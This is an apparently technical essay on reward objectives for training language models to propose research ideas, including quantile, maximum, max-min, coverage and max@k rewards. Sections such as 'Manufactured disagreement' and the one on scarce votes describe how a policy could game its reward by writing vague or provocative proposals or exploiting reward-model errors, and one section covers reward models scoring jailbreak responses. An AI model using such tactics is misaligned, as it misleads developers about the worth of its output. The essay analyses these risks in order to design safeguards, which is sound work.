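$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j R_{(j)}\right]$$

$R_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest reward. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on high ranks gives an upper-tail objective. The method computes each answer's update by comparing the average value of groups that include the answer with the average value of groups that don't.

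Parmas and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems using the average of the top two rewards in every four. Compared with GRPO, this raised the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was correct by 9.2 percentage points for one model and 2.2 for the other. Compared with training on only the best of four, it raised accuracy on a single attempt by 5.7 and 1.8 points. Averaging a few top results may therefore be a better way to seek the upper tail than relying on one. However, the evidence comes from repeated attempts at problems with correct answers, and Parmas and colleagues note that practical use would also have to account for errors in a reward model.

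Their mathematics still applies to small panels of raters. The $j$-th lowest of $k$ draws roughly estimates the $j/(k+1)$ quantile, so the highest of four scores is a crude estimate of the 0.8 quantile. With four raters drawn from a large population that splits as the ten raters did, C's highest score would average 8.6 instead of 10, and E's 4.1 instead of 1. A panel that small therefore enforces the quantile's 20% cutoff only loosely.

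*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces ranks with an exponential weighting of rewards:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is a risk setting, not the strength of the KL penalty. Values near zero give the mean, large positive values approach the maximum and large negative values approach the minimum. Applying this formula across raters makes the earlier assumption that each extra point multiplies an idea's value by a fixed factor. At $\beta = 1$ it gives C 8.8, D 7.8, E 7.7 and A 7.0, so E, with only one supporter, ranks above A, which has unanimous approval.

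### Lower quantiles and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues used quantiles in the opposite direction, to catch responses that look good by one standard and bad by another. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a harmful answer that a chatbot would normally refuse. Such an answer can score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness. They collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher.

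The reward models were trained on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. The prompts originally indicated which standard applied, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard to remove this cue.

| Reward model | Score used | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
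| Mean-and-variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical model scored the harmful response higher in 60 pairs when using its mean and in 25 when using its 0.01 quantile, compared with 47 for the standard model. Predicting a distribution therefore helped only when the score was the quantile rather than the mean, which supports the argument about expected scores. The size of the improvement may depend on the training settings, since a term in the categorical model's loss encouraged wider distributions. The experiment tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained with them.

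Dorka trained a chatbot with a reward that gives extra weight to low scores and so penalizes responses that divide raters. Compared with a chatbot trained on the mean, it had higher scores in the lowest quarter of the predicted distribution and a similar average. These scores came from the same reward model used in training, so they don't show that people would judge fewer responses to be bad.

The same caution would be a poor choice for a research-taste reward. The 0.01 quantile puts A at 7, B at 6.5, C and D at 4, and E at 1. This is again the consensus ranking, with C and D even further behind than under the mean.

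### When optimism pays

Caution makes sense for a chatbot because every answer goes to a user. Good answers to other users don't undo the harm of a dangerous one, and *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that an average can hide that harm. Research trials can work differently, because a team can drop an idea that fails and keep the best result.

Suppose a team can try another idea first and still fall back on A, which is worth 7. Suppose C has a 30% chance of being worth the 10 its supporters gave it and is otherwise worth 4. Trying C first then yields $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 7 = 7.9$ on average, which is 0.9 more than A alone. The trial is therefore worthwhile if it uses less than 0.9 points' worth of resources, even though C has a lower mean than A. The limit is 0.6 for D and 0.3 for E. C's limit would also be 0.3 if its supporters were right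 only one time in ten.

Economists who study search use the same calculation. With a result worth $z$ already in hand, another trial pays when the expected improvement exceeds its cost $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(X - z,\, 0)\right] > c$$

*Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) compares two distributions of results with the same mean and finds that the one more likely to produce very high values justifies a longer search. Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2025), in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, prove that in a search with a time limit, the best threshold for accepting a result is above the average result and rises when there is more time. This holds unless searching uses so many resources that it isn't worth starting.

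The best examples of cheap trials come from problems that a computer can score. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on a single problem, using an exponential objective that favours its best attempts. The paper argues that a policy's average reward can be very low as long as the policy beats the best known solution once. On a GPU programming task, the method produced code that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. A run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500, or about 2 cents per attempt.

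At that price, thousands of failures hardly matter. A vaccine trial takes years, may hurt people and can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea, so the case for optimism is much weaker there. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also measured the result of each attempt. The upper quantile of expert scores is only a prediction that some experts will like an idea, and a policy may raise it without producing better ideas.

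### Manufactured disagreement

A policy can create disagreement by writing vague proposals. Suppose one proposes to "use evolutionary principles to slow antibiotic resistance". Three microbiologists in ten might imagine a clever scheme for rotating drugs and give it a 10, while the rest see no plan and give it a 4. If the proposal spelled out an ordinary scheme that everyone scored 7, its 0.8 quantile would fall from 10 to 7, so training on that quantile would push the policy to leave out the details. Writing can plausibly have this much effect, since misreadings and confusing text caused 23% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues classified.

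A policy can also score well by being provocative. Under a quantile objective, it must still please more than a share $1-\tau$ of the raters, but antagonizing the rest doesn't lower its score. A proposal that flatters one school of thought and insults its rivals scores as well as one that flatters the same school and merely bores the rivals. Under a spread bonus, the insult can increase the reward because it widens the spread of ratings.

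The policy can also raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors, without dividing any real experts. Suppose 15% of experts would support a certain kind of proposal, and the model's estimate of that share is typically off by 5 percentage points. About 16% of such proposals would then appear to have more than 20% support, and at $\tau = 0.8$ each would receive its supporters' full score. If supporters give 10 and everyone else gives 4, the same error would move the mean by only 0.3 points. A policy that tries thousands of proposals would learn to write more like the overestimated ones.

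Rewarding uncertainty can work well in a laboratory. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026) has a pure exploration setting that ranks candidate measurements by the standard deviation of the model's predictions. The candidates are features of a physical sample, so they can't change to raise the model's uncertainty, and measuring one gives the model more data about the sample. By contrast, a policy that writes proposals controls the text that the reward model scores, so it can write text that raises the model's uncertainty. Unless someone collects new ratings, that uncertainty remains and the policy can keep exploiting it for reward.

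*CURIO* (2026) is closer to this situation. It trains a language model on discovery problems and gives extra reward when a second model fails to predict how the first model's internal representations will change. In the paper, "novel" means hard to predict, not new in meaning. The reward also includes the task's own score, which should limit the reward for text that is merely strange, but a research-taste reward has no such independent score.

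### Safeguards

The evidence for several reasonable-looking safeguards comes from other tasks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave invalid solutions a reward of zero and used a KL penalty. Their system worked, but its success doesn't show how much either safeguard contributed. Neither would solve the problem for research proposals, because a vague proposal can pass any format check and a KL penalty restrains good unusual ideas along with bad ones.

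To guard against errors in the reward model, a developer could fit several models to different samples of the ratings and reward each proposal with the lowest 0.8 quantile that any of them predicts. Suppose three models estimate C's support at 26%, 30% and 33%. All three give it a 0.8 quantile of 10, so it keeps its reward. If they estimate a strange proposal's support at 5%, 12% and 35%, two of them give it the low score, so its reward is low despite the third estimate. Minority support can therefore still earn a proposal a high reward, but only when every model predicts enough of it. The method fails if all the models make the same mistake.

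Raters could help identify vague proposals by restating each one before they score it. If supporters and critics describe different projects, the policy should have to write a clearer version before it is rewarded for the disagreement. In TASTE, discussion did not raise overall agreement, so a lot of disagreement might remain after this step, and it would be more likely to concern the idea itself.

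A more direct check would be to regularly show a sample of the policy's proposals to experts whose scores were not used to train the reward model, and compare their support with the model's prediction. If the model predicts 30% support for a group of proposals and only 8% of the new experts support them, policy training should stop until the reward model has been trained on the new scores.

Experts should rate a proposal's danger separately from its promise. An expert may give a virology proposal a low score because it looks dull or because it could start an outbreak, and an upper quantile leaves out both objections. With separate ratings, the developer could reward a high quantile of promise but reject any proposal that even a few qualified raters considered dangerous. The jailbreak results offer some support for rejecting proposals on so few warnings. But mistaken raters could then block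 a good idea, so a person should review the rejections.

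## The maximum over models of individual raters

An upper quantile depends on how many raters support an idea, not on who they are. A developer who has kept the raters' identities can instead fit a separate reward model to each person and score an idea by its keenest supporter. If $\hat u_i(y)$ is the score that the model of rater $i$ predicts for idea $y$, the reward is

$$r_{\max}(y) = \max_i \hat u_i(y)$$

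Under this rule, a majority can't outvote a supporter, because low scores have no effect as long as someone's score is high. With perfect rater models, C and E from the five-idea example tie at 10, although C has three supporters in ten and E has only one. D gets 9, A gets 7 and B gets 6.5. If the reference model proposes the five ideas equally often and $\beta$ is 0.25, the best policy proposes C and E about half the time each. With the mean as the reward, the best policy would almost never propose E.

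The developer can also build one model per school of thought and average the scores within each school. Suppose raters 1–3 form one school, raters 4–6 another and the remaining four a third. C and D keep their scores of 10 and 9, but E falls to 3.25, the average of three 1s and a 10. If rater 10 is treated as a separate school, E returns to 10. So whether a lone expert has any influence depends on how the developer groups the raters.

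Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues offer a way to find schools that nobody has labelled. Their method starts with many random reward functions and shuffles the recorded preferences. It keeps the functions that rank the first pair correctly, then those that also rank the second correctly, and so on, skipping any preference that no remaining function satisfies. The method repeats this with new orders and makes small random changes to the functions it keeps, which produces a set of functions that fit conflicting groups of preferences. The proof that each group's best policy belongs in such a set assumes noiseless preferences. If some ratings are careless, the method could keep a function because it fits a mistake, and that function could then set the reward under a maximum.

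### What rater models need

Modelling individual raters requires a stable label for the person who gave each rating, and many data sets lack one. ICLR's review platform gives reviewers a new alias for each paper, as Wang notes, so nobody can fit a model to one reviewer or correct for that reviewer's leniency.

Each rater must also supply enough ratings, and *TIGER* used 2,000 per researcher. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which may need only a few comparisons from a new rater. Like the approach of Kalra and colleagues, it treats each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared ones. But it can't represent a rater whose preferences aren't such a mixture, and that may be the rater a maximum is meant to protect.

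The scores also need a common scale, since one person's 9 may be another's 7. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models rater $j$'s score $s$ as

$$s = \alpha_j \hat r + \beta_j$$

where $\hat r$ comes from a reward model trained on everyone's preferences. The offset $\beta_j$ captures leniency, and the slope $\alpha_j$ captures how much of the scale the rater uses. A slope estimated from a handful of ratings is unreliable, so Raj combines it with the population average:

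$$\alpha_j^{\text{new}} = \omega_j\, \alpha_j^{\text{own}} + (1 - \omega_j)\, \alpha^{\text{average}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of slopes between raters and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. The fewer ratings a person has given, the closer the resulting slope stays to the average. Raj treats the offsets the same way. Using these individual slopes and offsets instead of one slope and offset for everybody reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3 for 1,394 people who had each scored at least six chatbot responses from 0 to 100.

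The correction doesn't change the order of a person's scores as long as the slope is positive, so it can't help predict which of two responses that person prefers. It matters when a maximum compares scores from different people. A developer would then invert the conversion, as $(s - \beta_j)/\alpha_j$. For a rater with a slope of 0.5, a lead of 2 points becomes a lead of 4. The division also doubles any error in that rater's model, so people who use little of the scale could determine the maximum too often.

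### Training on one researcher's taste

Gu and colleagues went further than fitting rater models and trained a policy against each one. They collected 400 real research requests and had five language models propose an idea for each. The two PhD researchers rated the ideas from −2 to 2. For each researcher, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter reward model. The main part of its loss converts the researcher's ratings $y_1, \dots, y_5$ for one request into target probabilities:

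$$p_j = \frac{e^{y_j / T}}{\sum_k e^{y_k / T}}, \qquad T = 0.5$$

Training pushes the model's scores to produce the target probabilities. An idea rated 2 has 7.4 times the target probability of an idea rated 1, so the model learns mainly to identify the researcher's favourites. The models' agreement with their own researchers (77% and 80%) is probably slightly overstated, because Gu and colleagues measured it on the same requests they used to choose which version of each model to keep.

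They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, with no KL penalty. Before the reward model scored an idea, another language model rewrote it in neutral wording, so that hype alone would earn nothing. A quality judge, also a language model, could subtract up to 1 point each for faults in faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. These deductions can total 5 points, while a human researcher's ratings span only 4, so a shared standard of quality could outweigh the individual taste the system is supposed to learn.

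The PhD researchers each compared ideas from their own policy with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The first chose the policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the second in 17 of 30. Random choices would favor the policies in at least 36 of the 60 pairs about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the policies did better. Gu and colleagues also trained policies on ratings from three language models, and each model chose its own policy's ideas over those from another model's policy in at least 63% of pairs. The paper doesn't report this comparison for the two researchers, so we don't know whether either would prefer their own policy's ideas to those from the other's.

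Experiments that removed parts of the method point to a risk for any objective that can depend on a single rater model. One policy learned from the ratings of GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. Terra then compared ideas from the full version with ideas from versions missing one part. The version without the quality judge lost in 69 of 76 pairs, and the version without the taste reward lost in 51. Without the judge, the policy had probably found ways to raise the predicted score that didn't appeal to Terra.

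Gu and colleagues left each reward model on its own scale, which is harmless when each policy has only one reward model. But human ratings go up to 2 and language models' ratings go up to 7, and ideas from the policies trained on the language models' ratings averaged between 4.5 and 4.9, so a maximum over all five reward models would almost never depend on either PhD researcher's ratings.

### Personalized and aggregate judges

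A few past scores might be enough, instead of thousands. Hirota and colleagues tested this on 307 product ideas that language models had derived from patents and experts had scored on six criteria. The experts' exact scores often agreed no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.23 to 0.48 for the ideas based on language-processing patents.

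The personalized judge was a language model that saw up to nine examples of the expert's own scoring, while the aggregate judge saw examples from other experts. Hirota and colleagues then checked how much of each expert's top half of ideas was also in the judge's top half. A random choice would get about 50%. With nine examples, the results were:

| Criterion | Aggregate judge | Personalized judge |
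|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59.4% | 63.8% |
| Technical validity | 45.5% | 62.1% |
| Innovativeness | 68.1% | 56.0% |
| Competitive advantage | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| User need | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Market size | 48.6% | 66.7% |

Personal examples helped most with technical validity and market size. They did worse on innovativeness, the criterion closest to research taste. Experts agreed more about innovativeness than about most other criteria, so colleagues' scores may have been nearly as informative there. Nine examples may also be too few to learn what is distinctive about one person.

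In one case, a strict expert gave an idea about medical-records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalized judge also gave it 2, while the aggregate judge gave it 4. Both judges described the idea as a plausible extension of known technology and differed mainly in how much credit that deserved. A maximum over two such judges would return the 4, which reflects a lower bar rather than special insight into the idea.

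### Why the highest score runs too high

Suppose an idea's true value is $q$, and each of $n$ rater models gives it $q$ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score is then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat u_i\right] = q + \sigma\, m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 raters and 2.51 for 100. The typical error of the mean, by contrast, falls from about $0.32\sigma$ with 10 raters to $0.10\sigma$ with 100. Adding raters improves a mean and makes a maximum worse.

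Taking the maximum usually raises the scores of unfamiliar ideas more, because reward models usually make larger errors on them. If every idea gained the same amount, the ranking would stay the same on average. Suppose a familiar idea is worth 7 and the errors in its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, while a strange idea is worth 5 and its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Ignoring the cap at 10, the highest of ten scores averages 7.8 for the familiar idea and 8.1 for the strange one. With 100 rater models, the averages are 8.3 and 10.0. The worse idea scores higher on average in both cases, and its lead grows as the developer adds rater models.

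A policy also searches over ideas. If it writes 100 equally good ideas and ten models score each of them, the highest of the 1,000 scores is on average $3.24\sigma$ too high. Training would then make ideas like the one that received it more common.

Lenient models have too much influence on the maximum. If one of ten models scores everything $2\sigma$ higher than the others for no good reason, it gives the highest score about 67% of the time instead of 10%. Models that occasionally overrate poor ideas are as damaging. If each model independently has a 2% chance of wrongly giving a poor idea a 10, at least one of ten models will do so 18% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 87% of the time.

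The rater models' errors are not fully independent when the models share a base model, as in *TIGER*. If the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the upward bias shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_n$, or $1.09\sigma$ for ten models with a correlation of one half. The shared part of the error remains, and a policy that learns to exploit it raises every model's score at once.

All of this assumes that raters would agree if they made no errors. If rater 10 is the only one who understands the method that E relies on, that rater's score of 10 is informative and the other nine scores are too low. Among rejected ICLR papers with the same mean score, however, those that only one reviewer supported were not cited more than the others.

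### The incentive to exaggerate

Raters who know the rule can exploit it. Changing one of ten scores from 4 to 10 raises an idea's mean by 0.6 points, but it raises the maximum to 10. D's supporters could report a 10 instead of a 9 and tie with C. If everyone did this, all the raters' favourites would tie. Critics could respond only by overstating their support for another idea, since scoring an idea lower wouldn't reduce its maximum.

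The median is much harder to manipulate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that misreporting never helps a rater who only wants to bring the median closer to his or her true rating. But the median score is 4 for C and D and 1 for E, so using the median does not help minorities.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general limit. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. In the worst case, any such method achieves at most $1/k$ of the average welfare that the best policy would provide, where $k$ is the number of raters. The proof treats training as an election and uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. A single dishonest rater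 can also almost completely ruin the result of one non-strategyproof method designed to maximize average welfare.

People paid to label chatbot responses may not know or care how a developer combines their scores. Researchers judging ideas in their own field have more reason to care, because the ideas that score well may get funding.

### Maximizing the lowest score instead

Developers have also used separate reward models for the opposite purpose, to protect whoever is least satisfied. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes the objective

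$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ u_g(y) \right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $u_g$ is the reward for group $g$. It follows the egalitarian principle that a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare.

In the five-idea example, suppose each rater is a group and there is no penalty. Raters 7–9 scored no idea above 7, the score they gave A, so no policy can give them an average above 7. Proposing A every time gives all ten raters exactly 7, so the best policy proposes only A, the consensus idea.

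A policy can still favour contested ideas when it can split its proposals between different groups' favourites. If only raters 1–6 counted and A were off the list, proposing C 45% of the time and D the rest of the time would give both groups an average score of about 6.7, compared with 6.5 for always proposing B. This works only if every group has a favourite and the consensus ideas are fairly weak.

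*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) shows that, in its setting, maximizing average welfare and maximizing the welfare of the worst-off group (max-min) have the same statistical error rate, so the choice is mainly about whom the policy should serve. In practice, though, *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation. Max-min also gives the strictest rater the most influence, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate it. It makes sense for a chatbot that has to be acceptable to everyone who uses it, but in research, where most people can ignore a project they dislike, it gives objections more power than they need.

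### One vote per reviewer

The golden ticket is the human counterpart of the maximum, with a limit on how often each reviewer can use it. Under the rules in Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment* (2024), three reviewers independently score each anonymous application. Each reviewer also has one decisive vote for an application they find truly extraordinary. The foundation tries to fund every application that receives such a vote, along with those that have the best reviews overall. Its review sheet requires a written comment with the vote. Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment 2025* (2025) says the vote is meant to protect breakthrough ideas that can look unripe or naive and that panels deciding by consensus may exclude.

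Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025) lists 21 reviewers. In the 2023 round, 49 of more than 400 projects won grants, according to the University of Copenhagen's *The unorthodox research ideas still have golden days* (2023). With 21 reviewers and 400 applications, each reviewer would have about 57 to read and one vote to cast, so votes could decide at most 21 of the 49 grants. If each reviewer could vote for a tenth of the applications they read, and they judged independently, about 108 applications would receive at least one vote, more than twice the number funded.

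Scarcity also makes a decisive vote more informative than a top score, which shows only that an application met one reviewer's standard, and lenient reviewers have low standards. A decisive vote identifies the reviewer's favourite among dozens of applications, and lenient reviewers get no more votes than strict ones. Reviewers also gain nothing by exaggerating, since every vote counts the same.

Reviewers can still misjudge when to use a wildcard vote. Feliciani (2026, *Wildcard in the review panel*) distinguishes votes cast before reviewers know their colleagues' opinions, as at Villum Fonden, from votes cast during or after a panel discussion. An early vote may go to an application that would have won anyway. Voting later avoids this, but a reviewer may hesitate to back a risky project after hearing everyone else dismiss it. Feliciani also expects that collecting enough rescued projects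 for a statistical evaluation will take many years.

### Scarce votes for a trained policy

A developer could put the same limit on rater models. The policy would generate a batch of ideas, each rater model would select a fixed number of its highest-scored ideas, and only those would earn a reward. If the batch were the five ideas and each model had one pick, C, D and A would get three picks each, E would get one and B none, so the two contested ideas with several supporters would tie with the consensus idea. The models wouldn't need a common scale, because each would rank only its own scores.

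The developer has to keep the total number of picks fixed when adding raters. Ten models with five picks each can reward at most 50 ideas in a batch of 1,000, but a hundred models could reward half the batch. The developer also has to group near-duplicates. If the policy writes ten versions of C, the models of C's three supporters may each pick a different version, and each of those versions will appear to have only one supporter.

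Unlike a funder's applicants, a policy adapts its next batch of ideas to the last round of picks. Each model makes its picks even when every idea in the batch is poor, so a pick should count only if the idea also clears a minimum score, which requires calibrated scales after all. The policy may also learn to produce ideas that fool the least reliable model and get all of its picks, which a limit on picks can't prevent.

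Requiring several supporters is a better defence. If an idea needs three, its reward in effect depends on its third-highest score, which with ten models is on average only $0.66\sigma$ too high, compared with $1.54\sigma$ for the highest. If each model has a 2% chance of wrongly giving a poor idea a 10, and their errors are independent, the chance that three or more of the ten do so is less than one in a thousand. C and D would pass and E would not. The required number of supporters should be set as a share of the raters, because with 100 models even the third-highest score is about $1.9\sigma$ too high.

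With this requirement, the objective is close to an upper quantile and excludes lone experts by design. But the developer still knows whose models selected each idea and can ask those people. If the models of raters 1–3 select C, three reviews are enough to check whether those raters actually support it. If they reject it, their scores go into the training data and C loses its reward. The developer could handle E in the same way, by asking rater 10 for a real score and a written reason before rewarding the policy for proposing it.

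## Diversity across a whole research agenda

All the rewards so far score each idea separately, regardless of what else the policy proposes. But funders and laboratories usually pursue several ideas at once. If an agenda already includes A from the five-idea example, adding B contributes almost nothing, because B is a close variant of A, even though it has the second-highest mean. C has a lower mean, but raters 1–3 value it much more than A. To reward choosing C over B, a developer has to score whole sets of ideas.

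### The coverage objective

The coverage objective finds each rater's favourite idea in the set and averages those top scores over the raters. For a set $S$ and $n$ raters, it is

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z} \max_{y \in S} u(y, z)$$

An agenda with only A has a coverage of 7. Adding C lifts raters 1–3 from 7 to 10 and leaves everyone else at 7, so coverage rises to 7.9. The greedy method builds an agenda by repeatedly adding whichever idea raises coverage most:

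| Step | Idea added | Who gains | Gain | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Everyone | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | C | Raters 1–3 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 3 | D | Raters 4–6 | 0.6 | 8.5 |
| 4 | E | Rater 10 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| 5 | B | Nobody | 0 | 8.8 |

B comes last because every rater already has an idea they like better. With room for only one idea, coverage is the same as the mean, so A wins. Coverage helps contested ideas only when the agenda has room for more than one idea.

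*Budgeted Social Choice*, by Lu and Boutilier, studies the general problem of choosing a limited number of options for people with different tastes. It shows that standard ways of combining people's rankings do poorly at this. The good solutions it describes typically include different options for different types of people.

The formula can be read in two ways. The raters may be people who will each use the idea they value most, as when several schools of thought share a budget. Or each rater may stand for one of several equally probable hypotheses about which ideas will work. In that case, $F(S)$ is the expected value of the best idea once the results show which rater was right.

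### Why greedy selection works

Coverage has diminishing returns, which means that an idea never adds more to a larger set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. For one rater, a new idea $y$ adds

$$\max\left(0,\; u(y,z) - \max_{y' \in S} u(y', z)\right)$$

The rater's current best score never falls as the agenda grows, so this gain never increases. The same is true of the gain averaged over raters. For example, B would add 6.5 to an empty agenda, 1.75 to an agenda with only C, and nothing once A is included.

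Diminishing returns also limit how badly the greedy method can do. Let $F^*$ be the coverage of the best possible set of $k$ ideas. At any step, adding all $k$ of those ideas to the current set would bring its coverage to at least $F^*$. Their separate gains must add up to at least the remaining gap, so one of them closes at least $1/k$ of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ steps, the gap is at most

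$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k F^* \le \frac{F^*}{e}$$

The greedy set therefore achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage, provided no score is negative.

In the five-idea example, the greedy method finds the best set of every size, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose four raters score three ideas and there is room for two. All four give X a 6. Raters 1 and 2 give P a 10 and Q a 0, while raters 3 and 4 give P a 0 and Q a 10. The greedy method picks X first, because its mean score is 6 and the others' is 5. It then adds either P or Q, for a coverage of 8, whereas P and Q together have a coverage of 10.

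Checking every possible set would avoid such mistakes but quickly becomes impractical, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten ideas from a hundred. Lu and Boutilier show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can solve every large case efficiently.

### The best of several samples

Reinforcement learning already generates several ideas for each prompt, so rewarding the best of them looks like an easy way to get variety. The max@k objective is the expected highest reward among $k$ samples from the policy. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives a training update for this objective, for cases where users will also generate several answers and keep the best.

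Whether this rewards coverage depends on the order in which the developer takes the average and the maximum:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_z \max_{y \in S} u(y,z)}_{\text{average of each rater's best}} \qquad \underbrace{\max_{y \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_z u(y,z)}_{\text{best average}}$$

For the set of A, C, D and E, the left-hand formula gives 8.8 and the right-hand formula gives 7. If the reward is an idea's mean score, max@k uses the right-hand formula, so adding C, D or E to a batch that contains A doesn't raise the batch's score. Without a KL penalty, the best policy still proposes A every time.

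With the penalty, max@k does preserve more variety. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\left( \frac{k}{\beta} \int_{-\infty}^{r(y)} F_{\pi^*}(t)^{k-1}\, dt \right)$$

Here $F_{\pi^*}(t)$ is the probability that a sample from this policy has a reward of at most $t$. The formula refers to the policy it defines, so it has to be solved numerically. For the five ideas, with equal starting frequencies and $\beta$ at 0.25, it gives these shares:

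| Idea | Mean score | Share with one sample | Share with the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 87% | 49% |
| B | 6.5 | 12% | 17% |
| C | 5.8 | 0.7% | 12% |
| D | 5.5 | 0.2% | 11% |
| E | 1.9 | almost 0 | 10% |

A's share falls because a second copy of A adds nothing to a batch that already has one. But Matrenok and colleagues also prove that max@k has the same best policy as ordinary training on a transformed reward that rises with the original one, so the ideas stay in order of mean score. An idea that all ten raters scored 5.8 would get the same share as C, while E gets 10% even though nine of the ten raters think it close to worthless.

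To reward coverage, the developer has to find each rater's best idea before averaging across raters. One way is to draw one rater at random for each batch, score all the samples with that rater's model and reward the highest score. The average reward over many batches equals the coverage objective. All the samples in a batch need the same rater, because if each had its own randomly drawn rater, four copies of C would earn 8.6 on average, although their coverage is only 5.8.

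With four samples and no penalty, the best policy for coverage proposes A 40% of the time, C 32%, D 24% and E just under 5%. It never proposes B. Its batches average about 8.0 in coverage, compared with 8.8 for the set of A, C, D and E, because independent samples often repeat an idea. The developer could avoid repeats by training the policy to write a whole agenda as one answer. Training might still concentrate on a single answer, but that answer could contain A, C, D and E.

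The developer must also decide how much credit to give each idea in a batch. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a method that credits a sample with its expected improvement over the best of the others. Applying this method to each rater separately in a batch of A, B, C and D gives C a credit of 0.9, D 0.6, A 0.2 and B nothing. A gets little because B could almost replace it. According to the paper, these credits are never negative, so using them without adjustment may reinforce poor choices.

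### Looking for one excellent result

The entropic objective that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used for discovery problems, $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$, applies the exponential weighting described earlier to a measured reward $R$, with $\beta$ again a risk setting. During training, each attempt gets the weight

$$w = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]}$$

At $\beta = 2$, an attempt with a reward of 7 gets 11 times the weight of one with a reward of 5.8. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large $\beta$ made early training unstable and a small one gave too little signal later, so they adjust $\beta$ automatically.

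Their system set several records. It lowered the best known upper bound for a combinatorics problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also improved the bound for one of two inequalities about functions, but not the other. It did not significantly beat the best human entry on a second GPU programming task. Its method for removing noise from gene-expression data scored better on a benchmark, but the expert who reviewed it cautioned that such improvements may not lead to new biological insights.

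On the first GPU task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Reuse lets new attempts start from earlier solutions. Lower times are better, and the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adjusted $\beta$ | Yes | 1,203 |
| Entropic, fixed $\beta$ | Yes | 1,484 |
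| Expected reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adjusted $\beta$ | No | 5,274 |
| Expected reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

Replacing the expected reward with the entropic objective cut the time by 39% with reuse but made almost no difference without it. These are single runs on one task, but they suggest that an objective favouring the best attempts helps most when the policy can build on those attempts.

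None of this protects contested ideas if $R$ is the mean of expert scores. The best policy under the entropic objective would still propose A every time, and a larger $\beta$ would only increase A's advantage over C. Yuksekgonul and colleagues defer work on fields where a program can't measure the result.

### Why a wide spread can be worth money

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) is the classic demonstration that a risky option can be worth trying before a safer one. In its example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one year and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. The interest rate is 10% a year.

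On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega is worth 19.7. The company should still develop omega first, because it can then stop if omega succeeds and develop alpha if omega fails. That plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that begins with alpha. The advantage is small, but most people would have started with alpha because it is cheaper, faster and less risky, and has a much higher expected value.

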